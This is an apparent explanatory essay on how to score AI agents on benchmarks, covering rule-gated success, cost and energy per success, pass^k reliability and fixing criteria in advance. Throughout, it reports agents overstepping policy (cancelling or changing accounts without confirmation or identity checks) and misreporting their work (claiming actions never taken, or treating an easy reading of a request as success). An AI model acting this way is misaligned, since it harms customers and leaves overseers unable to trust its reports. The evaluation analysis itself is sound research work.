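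On ShellBench, the share of correct attempts that failed a safety criterion ranged from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash. These differences are large enough to change which model comes first. The published rates imply that Gemini 4 Carbon met all the correctness criteria in about 68% of its attempts, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at about 67%. When the safety criteria also count, GPT-6 Astra leads with 62.5% and Gemini drops to fifth with 58.7%. The project page of *ClawsBench*, another benchmark of office-style tasks, shows a similar pattern, with Opus having the highest success rate of six models, 63%, and tying for the highest rate of unsafe actions, 23%.

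### The case for judging only the result

Comparing two databases gives the same result no matter who does it, but two graders may disagree about whether an agent described a refund policy fairly, because that takes judgement.

Judging only the result also leaves the agent free to choose its own method. τ²-Bench requires agents to use a calculator tool, but Claude sometimes added up prices in its reply instead, for example writing that $248 and $259 make $507. The sum is right, and skipping the tool saves time. Sharma and colleagues ask whether such disobedience is a flaw or a benefit. A rule that protected customers from an older model's poor arithmetic may only slow down a newer model.

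A correct result may also be worth counting because someone comparing models may want to know what each can do, apart from how well it follows one company's rules. The company can enforce many of those rules in software, for instance by blocking the cancellation tool until the customer has confirmed.

### The case for voiding the success

The main argument against counting these runs as successes is that a business couldn't accept some of them. The customer who agreed to pay $69 and lost $209 would want his $140 back, even though the database was correct. Some harms, such as showing private information to the wrong person, also leave no trace in the end state.

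An agent that breaks a rule in a successful run may also fail other runs for the same reason. For example, an agent that cancels tickets without checking eligibility gets the right result whenever the customer qualifies. If the benchmark includes many customers who don't qualify, the outcome score will reflect the problem even without a rule about checking. But rare, harmful cases may never come up in a few hundred tests. In the AgentPex study, OpenAI's o4-mini changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity in seven instances. This is harmless if the customer is genuine, but an impostor could exploit it.

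I think this is the stronger argument for gating, because it explains why a rule can matter even in a run where breaking it made no difference. But it doesn't justify gating on every rule. For example, if an agent breaks a rule against writing to a customer while calling a tool, that is very weak evidence that the next customer will be harmed.

### Which rules should count?

The disagreement is mostly about whether someone stated the rule, whether breaking it could do harm, and whether a grader can reliably detect a breach.

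An agent shouldn't lose credit for breaking an unwritten rule. In one run, a customer had seven flight reservations and suspected that some were mistakes. Claude found the ones that conflicted and cancelled the two she chose. AgentPex marked the run down partly because Claude didn't look up the reservations again after cancelling. That step came from a plan a language model had predicted for the task, not from the airline's policy. Checking again may well be sensible, since a tool can fail without reporting an error, but the airline would need to require it.

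AeroCopilotBench is a harder case. Its designers took the rules from published handbooks and fixed them before testing any models, but they didn't give the models the emergency procedures. A breach may therefore show ignorance rather than disregard for a known rule. That difference matters a lot to someone who could supply the handbook, but hardly at all to someone deciding whether the agent, as tested, is safe in a cockpit.

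The second issue is that some violations do more harm than others. Counting breaches would make Claude look like the worst of the three models in the AgentPex study. In 449 cases it wrote to the customer while calling a tool, compared with 29 for GPT-4.1 and none for o4-mini. But only o4-mini skipped identity checks, which it did seven times, and a bank or an airline would probably worry more about those seven cases than about Claude's 449. *Beyond Task Completion* acknowledges that its gate treats all violations alike, and suggests weighting them by risk.

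The word "safety" can cover very different faults. On one ShellBench task, 340 of 846 attempts failed a safety criterion against recommending a duplicate payment or a wrong invoice total, among other errors. On another, 646 of 846 failed a safety criterion because their plan didn't properly cover a child's school pickup. An answer could fail that criterion by leaving the pickup out. That seems closer to incomplete work than to a forbidden action, though the distinction might not matter to a parent who relied on the plan. Koc and colleagues don't measure how severe each failure is.

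Accurate detection matters because a gate turns every false alarm into a lost success. Human annotators checked 17 of the safety failures that ShellBench's judge had recorded and confirmed only ten. The sample is tiny, but if it is roughly typical, a good part of the 11% in the table could be grading error. False alarms also add up over repeated trials. If a grader wrongly flags 4% of clean runs, independently each time, a faultless agent would pass four trials in a row only 85% of the time.

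A program can avoid some of this uncertainty, but it may check something narrower than the rule. ST-WebAgentBench tests whether an agent asked for consent by measuring how closely its message resembles a template, so an agent that asked clearly in different words could fail. The breaches that are easiest to detect are often the least important. A program can reliably spot a message sent alongside a tool call, but catching a false statement about refunds takes a grader that understands the policy.

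It seems reasonable, then, to void a correct result only when the agent broke a declared rule, the breach could do real harm, and the grader can check for it reliably. Evaluators can report other breaches separately. AgentPex compromises by capping the overall score at the lowest score among its most important checks. In the run with the seven reservations, that gave Claude 85 out of 100.

Readers may still disagree about how strict the safety criteria should be, so it helps to publish the counts behind the score. ShellBench reports that 36,301 attempts passed, 33,858 failed only on correctness, 4,560 failed only on safety and 9,870 failed on both, with 11 unresolved. A reader who thinks the safety criteria are too strict can count the 4,560 as passes, which raises the pass rate from 42.9% to 48.3%.

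## What does each correct result cost, and can the agent repeat it?

An airline that uses an agent pays for its failed runs as well as its successful ones. Suppose the hundred runs in the earlier example cost $200 in total. Dividing that total by different counts gives four prices:

| Cost per | Number | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted task | 100 | $2.00 |
| Completed run | 90 | $2.22 |
| Correct result | 70 | $2.86 |
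| Valid success (correct, with all rules kept) | 50 | $4.00 |

The total cost stays the same, so the cost per counted run rises as fewer runs count. The airline probably cares most about the $4.00, because that is what it pays for each customer the agent serves properly.

Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, do the same calculation with electricity. They call each user request a goal, add up the energy of every attempt at every goal to get a total *E*, and divide it by three different counts:

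energy per submitted goal = *E* / *N*

energy per completed goal = *E* / *N*_c

energy per successful goal = *E* / *N*_s

*N* is the number of goals submitted, *N*_c is the number completed, and *N*_s is the number whose answer passed a check declared for that type of goal. The third formula corresponds to the $2.86 if the airline's check covers only the database, and to the $4.00 if the check also covers the rules.

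Counting the energy used by every attempt at a goal matters because agents retry. The agent in this study starts again after a timeout, a server error or a reply the software can't parse. On one reasoning goal, it failed twice and succeeded on the third attempt, using 487 joules and 21 model calls in total. Counting only the successful attempt would give 159 joules, about a third of the total.

Measuring energy per call also hides the energy used by retries. When the researchers forced up to two timeouts on an arithmetic goal, the average energy per goal rose from 2,072 to 5,468 joules, while the energy per call fell slightly, from 414 to 391 joules.

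### When nothing succeeds

If an agent has no successes, its cost per success is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero. Recording it as zero would make the worst agent look like the cheapest. Recording it as infinite would imply that the agent can never succeed, but an agent that failed 100 tasks might still succeed on the next one.

Panigrahy and colleagues report such figures as undefined, and report the energy used and the number of goals with them. They also calculate a lower limit by dividing the energy per submitted goal by the highest success rate the data plausibly allow. For an agent with no successes in 100 independent runs, that rate is about 3.6% at their 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, if each run costs $2, each success would cost at least $55.

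One of their models did fail every time. They gave four models the same 30 conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use that checks the final state of a simulated environment:

| Model | Completed | Successful | Joules per submitted goal | Joules per completed goal | Joules per successful goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96% | 86% | 983 | 1,029 | 1,145 |
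| Granite 8B | 100% | 0% | 1,860 | 1,860 | undefined |
| gpt-oss 20B | 96% | 78% | 2,223 | 2,322 | 2,834 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 76% | 3,458 | 3,458 | 4,546 |

Granite looks like the second-best choice by energy per submitted or completed goal. But the researchers read six of its runs and found that it had either written its tool calls as ordinary text, so that nothing happened, or claimed an action it never took. It may also have been slightly unlucky, because similar versions of Granite have an accuracy of about 7.5% on the leaderboard, and a model with that success rate would fail 30 conversations in a row about one time in ten.

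### Does counting only successes change which model is cheapest?

The full study covers 11,621 goals and eight models, which ran on three kinds of computer and one remote service. In one part, the researchers ranked models by energy use on seven types of goal, each attempted both with a single model call and with an agent, for a total of 14 rankings. Switching from energy per submitted goal to energy per successful goal changed which model ranked first in six of them.

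In all six, TinyLlama 1B lost first place to the much larger model Qwen3 30B. On an arithmetic question, for example, TinyLlama's agent used 622 joules per goal and Qwen3's used 724. But TinyLlama was right in only six of 60 runs and Qwen3 in all 30 of its runs, so TinyLlama used 6,224 joules per correct answer, nearly nine times as much as Qwen3.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few TinyLlama successes, so the researchers recalculated them using the highest success rate the data allowed for TinyLlama and the lowest for Qwen3. Five of the six changes remained.

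A developer can lower the cost per success without improving the agent, for instance by testing it on easier tasks or having it give up early on hard ones. An agent that attempted only the airline's 40 easiest requests might cost $1 per success but would help fewer customers than the one that costs $4 per success. The success rate should therefore appear next to the cost per success.

Leaving out some of the costs has a similar effect. In this study, measuring only the agent's own process would have captured about 5% of the energy, because the model ran in a separate server. An airline could make the same mistake by counting model fees but not tool charges or staff time. Any error in logging costs would also affect all four prices.

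### When do an agent's extra calls pay for themselves?

An agent may plan, call tools and check its work when a single model call would have answered the question. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much more often the agent succeeds than the single call would.

Let *E*_a and *E*_s be the energy per submitted goal for the agent and for the single call, and let *p*_a and *p*_s be their success rates. Energy per successful goal is energy per submitted goal divided by the success rate, so the agent is cheaper per success if

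*E*_a / *p*_a < *E*_s / *p*_s

Writing *R* for the ratio *E*_a / *E*_s and rearranging gives the break-even rule:

*p*_a > *R* × *p*_s

Since *p*_a can't exceed 1, the agent can use less energy per correct result only if *p*_s is less than 1/*R*. If the agent uses ten times as much energy per attempt, the single call has to fail more than 90% of the time. At that ratio, if the single call succeeds 5% of the time, the agent needs to succeed more than 50% of the time. The same rule applies to dollars.

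Panigrahy and colleagues compared an agent with a single model call. In all 41 comparisons where both succeeded at least ten times, the agent used more energy per success, from 1.84 to 51 times as much. In 40 of them, it would have used more per success even if it had solved every goal, because the single call already succeeded too often for the agent to make up the difference.

On 50 school maths problems, for example, Qwen3's agent used a tool every time and solved 45, while the single call solved 48. On one typical problem that both solved, the agent made a plan, worked out the solution twice and then wrote a final answer. The agent used 853 joules, and the single call used 142.

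The agent clearly outperformed the single call on one goal, an exact calculation that it could pass to a calculator. With Mistral 7B, the single call wrote out long workings and was right in three of 30 runs. The agent was right in 27 and used a third as much energy per run. With Qwen3, the agent used 1.43 times as much energy as the single call, but it was right all 30 times and the single call was never right.

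We can probably learn little about agents in general from these results. The models were small by current standards, and the agent retried only after errors and never checked whether its answer was right. A coding agent that runs tests and fixes its mistakes might gain more from the extra calls. The comparison also makes sense only for tasks that a single response could complete, which excludes tasks that need tools, such as canceling a reservation.

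### What a result is worth

A system that costs more per success can still be worth more overall. Suppose a single model call costs $0.10 per request and solves half of an airline's requests, while an agent costs $1 per request and solves 95%. Each success costs $0.20 with the single call and $1.05 with the agent. But if every solved request saves the airline $10, the airline gains an average of $4.90 per request with the single call (0.5 × $10 − $0.10) and $8.50 with the agent (0.95 × $10 − $1).

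Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) build this kind of calculation into their benchmark, *GitTaskBench*. In each of its 54 tasks, an agent must do a practical job, such as restoring a photo or extracting text from a PDF, using existing software from the code-sharing site GitHub. They report completion and correctness separately. The execution completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent produced a non-empty file in a readable format. The task pass rate is the share in which the output also met a quality threshold. In a speech task, for instance, the cleaned recording might need a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 15 decibels.

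The best system, Claude 3.7 in the OpenHands scaffold, produced usable files in 72% of the tasks but passed only 48%, so a third of those files weren't good enough. It cost about $30 per task. GPT-4.1 in the same scaffold passed 43% at $0.94 per task. Each passed task therefore cost roughly $62 with Claude and $2.20 with GPT-4.1. Both models date from 2025, but the comparison shows that a few extra points of accuracy can cost far more.

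The benchmark's third measure, the alpha value, estimates the average profit per task:

*α* = (1/*n*) Σ [(*T* × *MV* × *Q*) − *C*]

*T* is 1 if the agent produced a usable output and 0 if it didn't. *MV* is the market price of the job, taken from freelance websites. *Q* is a quality rating from 0 to 1, which five people assign by comparing the output with a human's work. *C* is the cost of the model calls. If a restored photo is worth $10, the agent's version rates 0.75 and the calls cost $1.50, the profit is $6. If the agent produces nothing, the loss is $1.50.

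Ni and colleagues found that agents often lost money on image jobs worth $5 to $10 once the average cost passed $1 or $2. Expensive jobs were profitable whenever the agent completed them. Of three models they compared on total alpha, DeepSeek V3 had the highest, even though GPT-4.1 passed more tasks at a lower average cost. DeepSeek presumably did better on the valuable jobs or earned higher quality ratings, so the result depends heavily on the mix of tasks and their assigned prices.

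The formula gives too much credit to poor work. *T* records only whether an output exists, so a photo with a rating of 0.25 still earns $2.50 even if it fails the pass threshold and no client would pay for it. The formula also has no term for harm. An agent that charged a customer the wrong amount could cost the airline far more than the model calls.

### Retrying until the answer is right

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, ask what it would cost to get one correct answer to a given problem. If one attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, their cost-of-pass is

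*v* = *C* / *R*

This assumes that attempts are independent, so the first success takes 1/*R* attempts on average. At $2 an attempt and a success rate of 0.7, cost-of-pass is $2.86, the same as the airline's cost per correct result. But the airline's figure is what it actually spent divided by the number of correct results it got, while cost-of-pass is a prediction of what someone would spend by trying again until an answer was right.

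That prediction assumes somebody knows whether to try again. Panigrahy and colleagues point out that a real agent often can't tell that its answer is wrong, so it returns the answer and stops. For example, an agent that miscounts the hours since a booking may wrongly conclude that the customer isn't eligible, tell them so, and never make the second attempt included in the formula.

If the airline pays someone to check each answer, it should add the price of checking to *C*. A $1 check that is always accurate raises the cost per correct result to ($2 + $1) / 0.7, or about $4.29. Erol and colleagues exclude checking from their main results but explain how to include it.

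They also show how badly the measure can go wrong without it. They considered a cheap model that answers multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, its cost-of-pass was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. The $8.07 includes the cost of a human expert where the expert was cheaper. With four options, a random guesser needs four tries on average, and each try costs almost nothing. But only someone who already knows the answer can pick out the correct guess.

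Using an average success rate can also understate the cost of a correct result. Suppose an agent always solves one task and solves another 40% of the time, at $2 an attempt. Retrying until it succeeds costs $2 for the first task and an average of $5 for the second, or $3.50 per task. Dividing $2 by the average success rate of 0.7 gives $2.86. If the agent can never solve a task, Erol and colleagues set the cost-of-pass to infinity. They can do this because *R* in their formula is the true probability of success, though in practice they have to estimate it from a few attempts.

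Their solution is to let a human do the tasks that the model can't do cheaply. They estimated that a human would cost $2.06 per task on 16 tasks from τ-bench. Giving each task to either the human or GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whichever was cheaper, lowered the average to $1.22. To save that much in practice, a company would need to know in advance which of the two would be cheaper for each task.

### One success in several tries, or success every time

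Retrying is useful when there is a reliable way to identify a correct attempt. Programmers often have software tests for this, so code benchmarks commonly use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. But if a customer service agent wrongly cancels a customer's ticket, it doesn't help the customer that three other runs would have got it right. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, for τ-bench.

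For a single task with success probability *p* and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

At *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 4, pass@4 is 0.99 and pass^4 is 0.24. With *k* = 1, both equal the success rate. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that attempts often aren't fully independent. For example, if the same outage hits all four runs, they will probably all fail.

An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the standard estimators are

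pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. The five runs form ten possible groups of three. All three runs succeeded in four of those groups, so pass^3 is 0.4. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1.

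Cubing the observed success rate, which gives 0.8³ = 0.51, is simpler but biased. If an agent solves a task half the time, the true pass^2 is 0.25. Over two runs, it succeeds twice with probability 0.25, once with probability 0.5 and never with probability 0.25. Squaring the observed rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, an average of 0.375. The estimator above gives 1, 0 and 0, which averages to the correct 0.25. The corresponding simple method for pass@k consistently gives values that are too low, which is why Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced their estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.

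The formulas also require *n* to be the number of separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases instead. A program that passes nine of its ten tests counts as one failed attempt, not nine successes out of ten.

### Agents with the same average

The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. Three agents could each succeed in 70% of their runs:

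| How the successes are spread | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 40% of the time | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 70% of tasks always succeed, 30% never do | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the tasks that always succeed contribute 0.5 × 1 to pass^4. The others contribute 0.5 × 0.4⁴, or about 0.01, for a total of 0.51. Raising the average to the fourth power instead would give 0.24 for all three agents.

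Real agents seem to be closer to the lower rows. In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o was evidently dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different test, which gave agents ten versions of each type of task in the business software ServiceNow. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 78.7% and handled all ten versions of 40.6% of the task types. If all the tasks had been equally difficult and failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 9%. This test measures whether an agent can handle variations on a job, which may matter more to an employer than whether it can repeat the same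 one.

For a company, the agent in the last row of the table may be the most useful of the three. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can work on a fixed set of failures, or keep those tasks away from the agent, but can't do this if different tasks fail each time. The company would have to identify the failing tasks itself, because most of the agents the Princeton researchers studied couldn't tell which tasks they would get wrong. In one group of *DMAIC-Bench* tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 as pass@3, so it got each task right either all three times or not at all. On another group of 18 tasks, 11 of the 13 agents tested had a pass^3 of zero.

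None of this is visible when each task runs only once, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes as too common. The Princeton researchers run each task five times. More runs can't make up for having too few tasks, though. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average is

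(*τ*² + *σ*²/*N*) / *M*

where *τ*² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and *σ*² is the average variance of a single run on a given task. For the agent in the second row, *τ*² is 0.09 and *σ*² is 0.12. With 50 tasks, the standard error of its average is 6.5 percentage points with one run per task and 4.9 with four. Even with unlimited runs it would still be 4.2, because another 50 tasks might be easier or harder.

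## Why must objectives and criteria be fixed before the agent runs?

Pass rates, costs per success and pass^k all depend on how many runs count as successes. An evaluator can change that number after the runs, without changing the agent, by redefining success. Fixing the objective and the criterion in advance guards against this. Even an honest evaluator has a more basic reason to fix them first.

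### Success at what?

Whether an end state counts as a success depends on what the user asked for and what the rules allow. Suppose an agent cancels an uninsured economy ticket and refunds the fare. If the customer bought the ticket six hours ago and asked to cancel it, the agent did the right thing. If they bought it three days ago, the agent broke the airline's policy. If they only asked what cancelling would cost, they lost a ticket they wanted. The database change is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to judge whether the agent succeeded.

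The same goes for claims about an agent as a whole. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) describe a series of levels they developed for the industry consortium MLCommons, which an agent product climbs by passing harder tests. One of the early levels requires a defined list of the tasks and contexts the product supports. Without that list, they argue, nobody can make the claims at later levels, such as that the product protects confidential data or resists attacks.

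The criterion only needs to be independent of the results, and writing it before the agent runs is the easiest way to ensure this. An evaluator who hadn't seen any results could write it afterwards equally well, but evaluators usually have seen them, and readers can't check whether they have.

### How the criterion can decide the winner

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 airline tasks:

| | Correct results | Valid successes | Correct results that broke a rule |
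|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Agent B | 58 | 55 | 3 |

A wins by four if only the result matters, and B wins by five if the agent must also follow the rules. Both criteria are defensible, so an evaluator who sees this table before choosing one can pick the winner and still justify the choice. A reader who sees only the chosen column couldn't tell that the criterion was chosen this way.

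If the runs are independent, the standard error of each difference is about seven percentage points, so both leads could easily be due to chance. The choice of criterion matters most when results are this close.

An evaluator who can choose among several criteria can nearly always find one that favours the agent they prefer. Suppose two agents are equally good and the evaluator can compare them on five independent criteria. Ignoring ties, the preferred agent has a 50% chance of leading on each criterion, so it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of leading on at least one.

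Requiring a statistically significant difference helps, but doesn't solve the problem. By the usual standard, a test has a 5% chance of showing a difference where there is none. With five independent criteria, the chance of at least one spurious difference is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

With 20 criteria, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Half of these false alarms would favour the other agent, so an evaluator who wants a particular winner has about a 12% chance of finding a "significant" result to report. With a single criterion chosen in advance, that chance would be 2.5%.

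Real criteria overlap, since a valid success must also be correct. With five criteria, each tested at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one spurious difference is therefore between 5%, if they all measure the same thing, and 25%, the sum of the five separate chances. A simple correction is to test each of the five at a stricter 1% threshold, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. But readers can apply this correction only if they know how many criteria the evaluator tried, and they usually don't know unless the evaluator declared the criteria beforehand.

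### Preregistration and the garden of forking paths

Scientists in other fields have long faced this problem, and one of their remedies is preregistration. Before collecting data, researchers put their hypothesis, main outcome and planned analysis in a dated public record. Medical researchers register clinical trials this way so that if a drug fails to improve survival, nobody can quietly make another outcome the main one. Declaring an agent benchmark's criterion before the run likewise prevents anyone from quietly replacing it after seeing the results.

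Honest researchers need this protection too. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the phrase "garden of forking paths" to describe cases where a researcher runs only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. Even though the researcher didn't go looking for a good result, the data influenced the choice of test, which makes a spurious finding more likely than if the test had been chosen in advance.

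Evaluating an agent involves many such choices, including whether timeouts count as failures, whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation, whether a task that looks broken should stay in the evaluation, whether partial success gets any credit, and which grader has the final say. Even with only two options for each of these five choices, there would be 32 ways to score the same runs.

Suppose the evaluator expected A to win but sees B ahead by 55 valid successes to 50. They read A's failed runs and find seven where the agent did something reasonable that the goal database didn't allow for. Counting those seven puts A ahead, 57 to 55. Each correction may be fair, but the evaluator never read B's failures, which might have contained six similar cases and put B back in front with 61. A rule set beforehand that reviewers must read either every agent's failures or none would have prevented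 this mistake.

A criterion declared early can still be wrong, as when a goal database on τ-bench overlooked a legitimate solution. Evaluators can also run several benchmarks, each with fixed criteria, and publish only the most flattering result, unless they also declare the benchmarks in advance. They can still analyze the runs afterwards in ways they hadn't planned, as long as the report labels those findings as exploratory.

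### Using the same criteria for every agent

In the hundred-run example, 70% and 50% were both accurate scores for the same agent. If one vendor publishes the first kind of score and a competitor publishes the second, the gap doesn't show which product is better. McGregor and colleagues complain that organisations use such different benchmarks, methods and metrics that meaningful comparison between products is nearly impossible.

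*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, separates the conditions under which a model works from how an evaluator grades it. The conditions can sometimes differ between models. For example, an evaluator who wants to know the most each model can do may give them different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. But the scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always be the same, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in judging.

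A criterion set before the runs is also easier to apply to other agents. If an evaluator writes a rubric while reading one agent's refund letters, the rubric may reward habits of that agent that have little to do with the letters' quality, such as putting the reference number in the first line.

### Agents that set their own goals

An agent often has to interpret a vague request. If the grader accepts the agent's own interpretation, the agent can succeed at almost anything by choosing an easy version of the task. For example, if a customer writes "please sort out my trip", the agent might explain how to cancel a booking on the website and report that it has resolved the issue, which is true on a generous reading of the request. Similarly, an agent that plans four steps, drops the hardest one and finishes the other three could report that it completed 100% of its revised plan.

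The designers therefore have to define success without relying on the agent's account of it. They also have to make sure the agent can learn what it needs to know from the prompt, the policy or the customer. The prompts in some coding benchmarks omit things that the hidden tests require.

Fixing the objective in advance is harder when the user changes the task while the agent is working. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do it. An agent directs one to three simulated robots that do jobs such as sorting laundry and delivering items. The user may add a job, change a rule, or tell the agent to stop one job, do another and then return to the first. The designers wrote these changes into each episode in advance, without telling the agent what was coming.

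The specification for an episode lists every subgoal, including those that the agent hears about only later. If the user will interrupt job X with job Y, the designers split X into *X*₁, the part due before the interruption, and *X*₂, the rest. The required sequence is then

*X*₁ → *Y* → *X*₂

Suppose a robot has to deliver ten parcels, and after four of them the user asks for an urgent delivery. *X*₁ is the first four parcels, *Y* is the urgent delivery and *X*₂ is the other six parcels. If the robot makes the urgent delivery and then stops, the episode is a failure because the specification still requires the last six parcels, even though the robot might seem to have obeyed its latest instruction.

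The benchmark also gives partial credit, as the average share of subgoals that the agent completed:

*GC* = (1/*n*) Σ |*G*⁺| / |*G*|

where *n* is the number of episodes, |*G*| is the number of subgoals in an episode's specification, and |*G*⁺| is the number the agent completed. It matters that |*G*| is fixed. Suppose an agent finishes its first job and then stalls before the user can mention a second. If the grader counted only the instructions that had arrived, the agent would score 100%. With the fixed list it scores 50%.

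Fixed subgoals also let evaluators see where agents go wrong. In episodes with several robots, GPT-6.1 Sol resumed an interrupted job in 12 of the 21 cases that called for it. Qwen3 4B, a small model that Bernat and colleagues had trained for these tasks, did so in none of its 12 cases. Across the four models they compared, 61% to 65% of failures ended with the agent either writing text when it should have acted or making no progress until time ran out. Writing text instead of acting, at least, is consistent with an agent treating the job as finished when it wasn't.

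This approach works because the designers script the interruptions, but real customers change their minds in unscripted ways. Even in the simulation, the agents don't all face the same difficulties, because a planned fault, such as a failed grasp, occurs only if the agent reaches that stage and uses the relevant skill.

### What a full declaration contains

The one-sentence objective in the flight case is enough to grade a straightforward run, but it leaves open most of the questions that could tempt an evaluator later. A fuller declaration might look like this:

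| Item | Entry for the flight refund |
|---|---|
| Required end state | This reservation is cancelled and the full fare is back on the original card |
| Required message | The agent tells the customer how much the refund is |
| Forbidden changes | Any change to another reservation, payment or customer record |
| Breaches that void a success | Cancelling before the customer has confirmed |
| Breaches to report separately | Not asking for the reason |
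| Acceptable alternatives | Any set of refunds to the original card that adds up to the fare |
| Limits | 10 minutes, 30 tool calls and $2 per run |
| Unfinished runs | Failures, except that the evaluator repeats runs hit by an outage at the model provider and reports how many |
| Impossible tasks | If the policy forbids cancelling, the booking stays as it was and the agent says that it can't cancel |
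| Grader | Version 1.2 of the database comparison, plus a named model, version and prompt for checking messages |
| Headline score | Share of valid successes over all tasks, with four runs of each |

Some of these entries settle cases where reasonable people would disagree. Under this declaration, an agent that makes the refund but then times out fails, but an airline that cares only about the customer could count it as a pass. Either choice is defensible if the airline makes it before finding out which agents tend to time out.

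Doing nothing can look like success on an impossible task, as when Mistral promised a forbidden cancellation on τ-bench but never made it. Requiring the agent to tell the customer that it can't cancel would have caught this. A task can also be impossible because the designers made a mistake, such as leaving the reservation out of the database. In that case, the fair solution is to remove the task for every agent, including any that passed.

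The list of acceptable alternatives is probably the hardest entry to write, because designers can only list the alternatives they imagine. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a solution the designers hadn't foreseen. A general condition, such as requiring refunds to add up to the fare, covers more cases than a list of approved methods, but designers still have to think of that condition.

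The grader's version matters because different versions can give different grades under the same written criterion. If the provider updates, halfway through a study, the model that checks the messages, a slightly different model grades the agents tested later.

The drawback of publishing all of this is that developers can train their agents on it. McGregor and colleagues plan to share only some information about MLCommons benchmarks and to refresh the data periodically. An evaluator can also publish the rules but keep the goal databases private. To prove later that the databases haven't changed, it can publish a cryptographic hash of them in advance. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and editing the file almost certainly changes the code.

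### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance on AI evaluation also starts with objectives. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark tests of language models and agents. The draft asks evaluators to define clear objectives and choose benchmarks that fit them, then run the evaluation, and finally analyse and report the results. Evaluators who start with a convenient benchmark will tend to measure what it covers, which may not fit their objectives.

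The objective also affects which statistic to report. According to the comment Princeton University researchers sent to NIST, the draft notes that a high-stakes risk assessment may focus on an agent's best or worst behaviour. An airline needs an average to know how many requests an agent can handle, but an average over ordinary requests is of little use for judging how badly the agent could overcharge someone. The researchers also want benchmarks to state explicit constraints on what an agent may do, so that evaluators can measure how often agents break them and how severely.

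NIST doesn't seem to have finished AI 800-2. Comments on the draft closed on March 31, 2026. The International Network's guidance from July still linked to the draft, and in early December the news list of NIST's AI centre included a newer draft on another subject but no final version of this one. This isn't conclusive, because the list is selective. The practices are voluntary in any case.

A second draft, announced in August in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights explains that an organisation states its objectives first and only then decides what to measure and how. It also warns that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence.

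The International Network says evaluators should define precisely what they are measuring, state what they have left out, and measure each component separately. Its document formally excludes tests of agents, which raise extra problems, but says that many of the practices still apply to them.

### Do evaluators know what they want in advance?

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found, in *Who Validates the Validators?*, that people often can't say what a good result looks like before they have seen any, though this advice assumes they can. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, and watched nine industry practitioners use it. Most of the participants worked with outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in one sentence.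 The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks, and marked outputs as good or bad along the way.

As participants marked more outputs, they reinterpreted their existing criteria and added new ones, and several wanted to change earlier marks. Two participants chose to mark some outputs before writing any criteria, and one of them discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

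Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs, and that some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs a person sees.

The study was small and short, and most participants worked on a task that someone else had written, so some of the drift may just reflect people learning an unfamiliar task. An airline that has issued refunds for decades has a much clearer idea of a correct refund than these participants had of a correct output. Still, the finding is plausible, and it could well apply more strongly to agents, whose work is longer and more varied than a few lines about a tweet.

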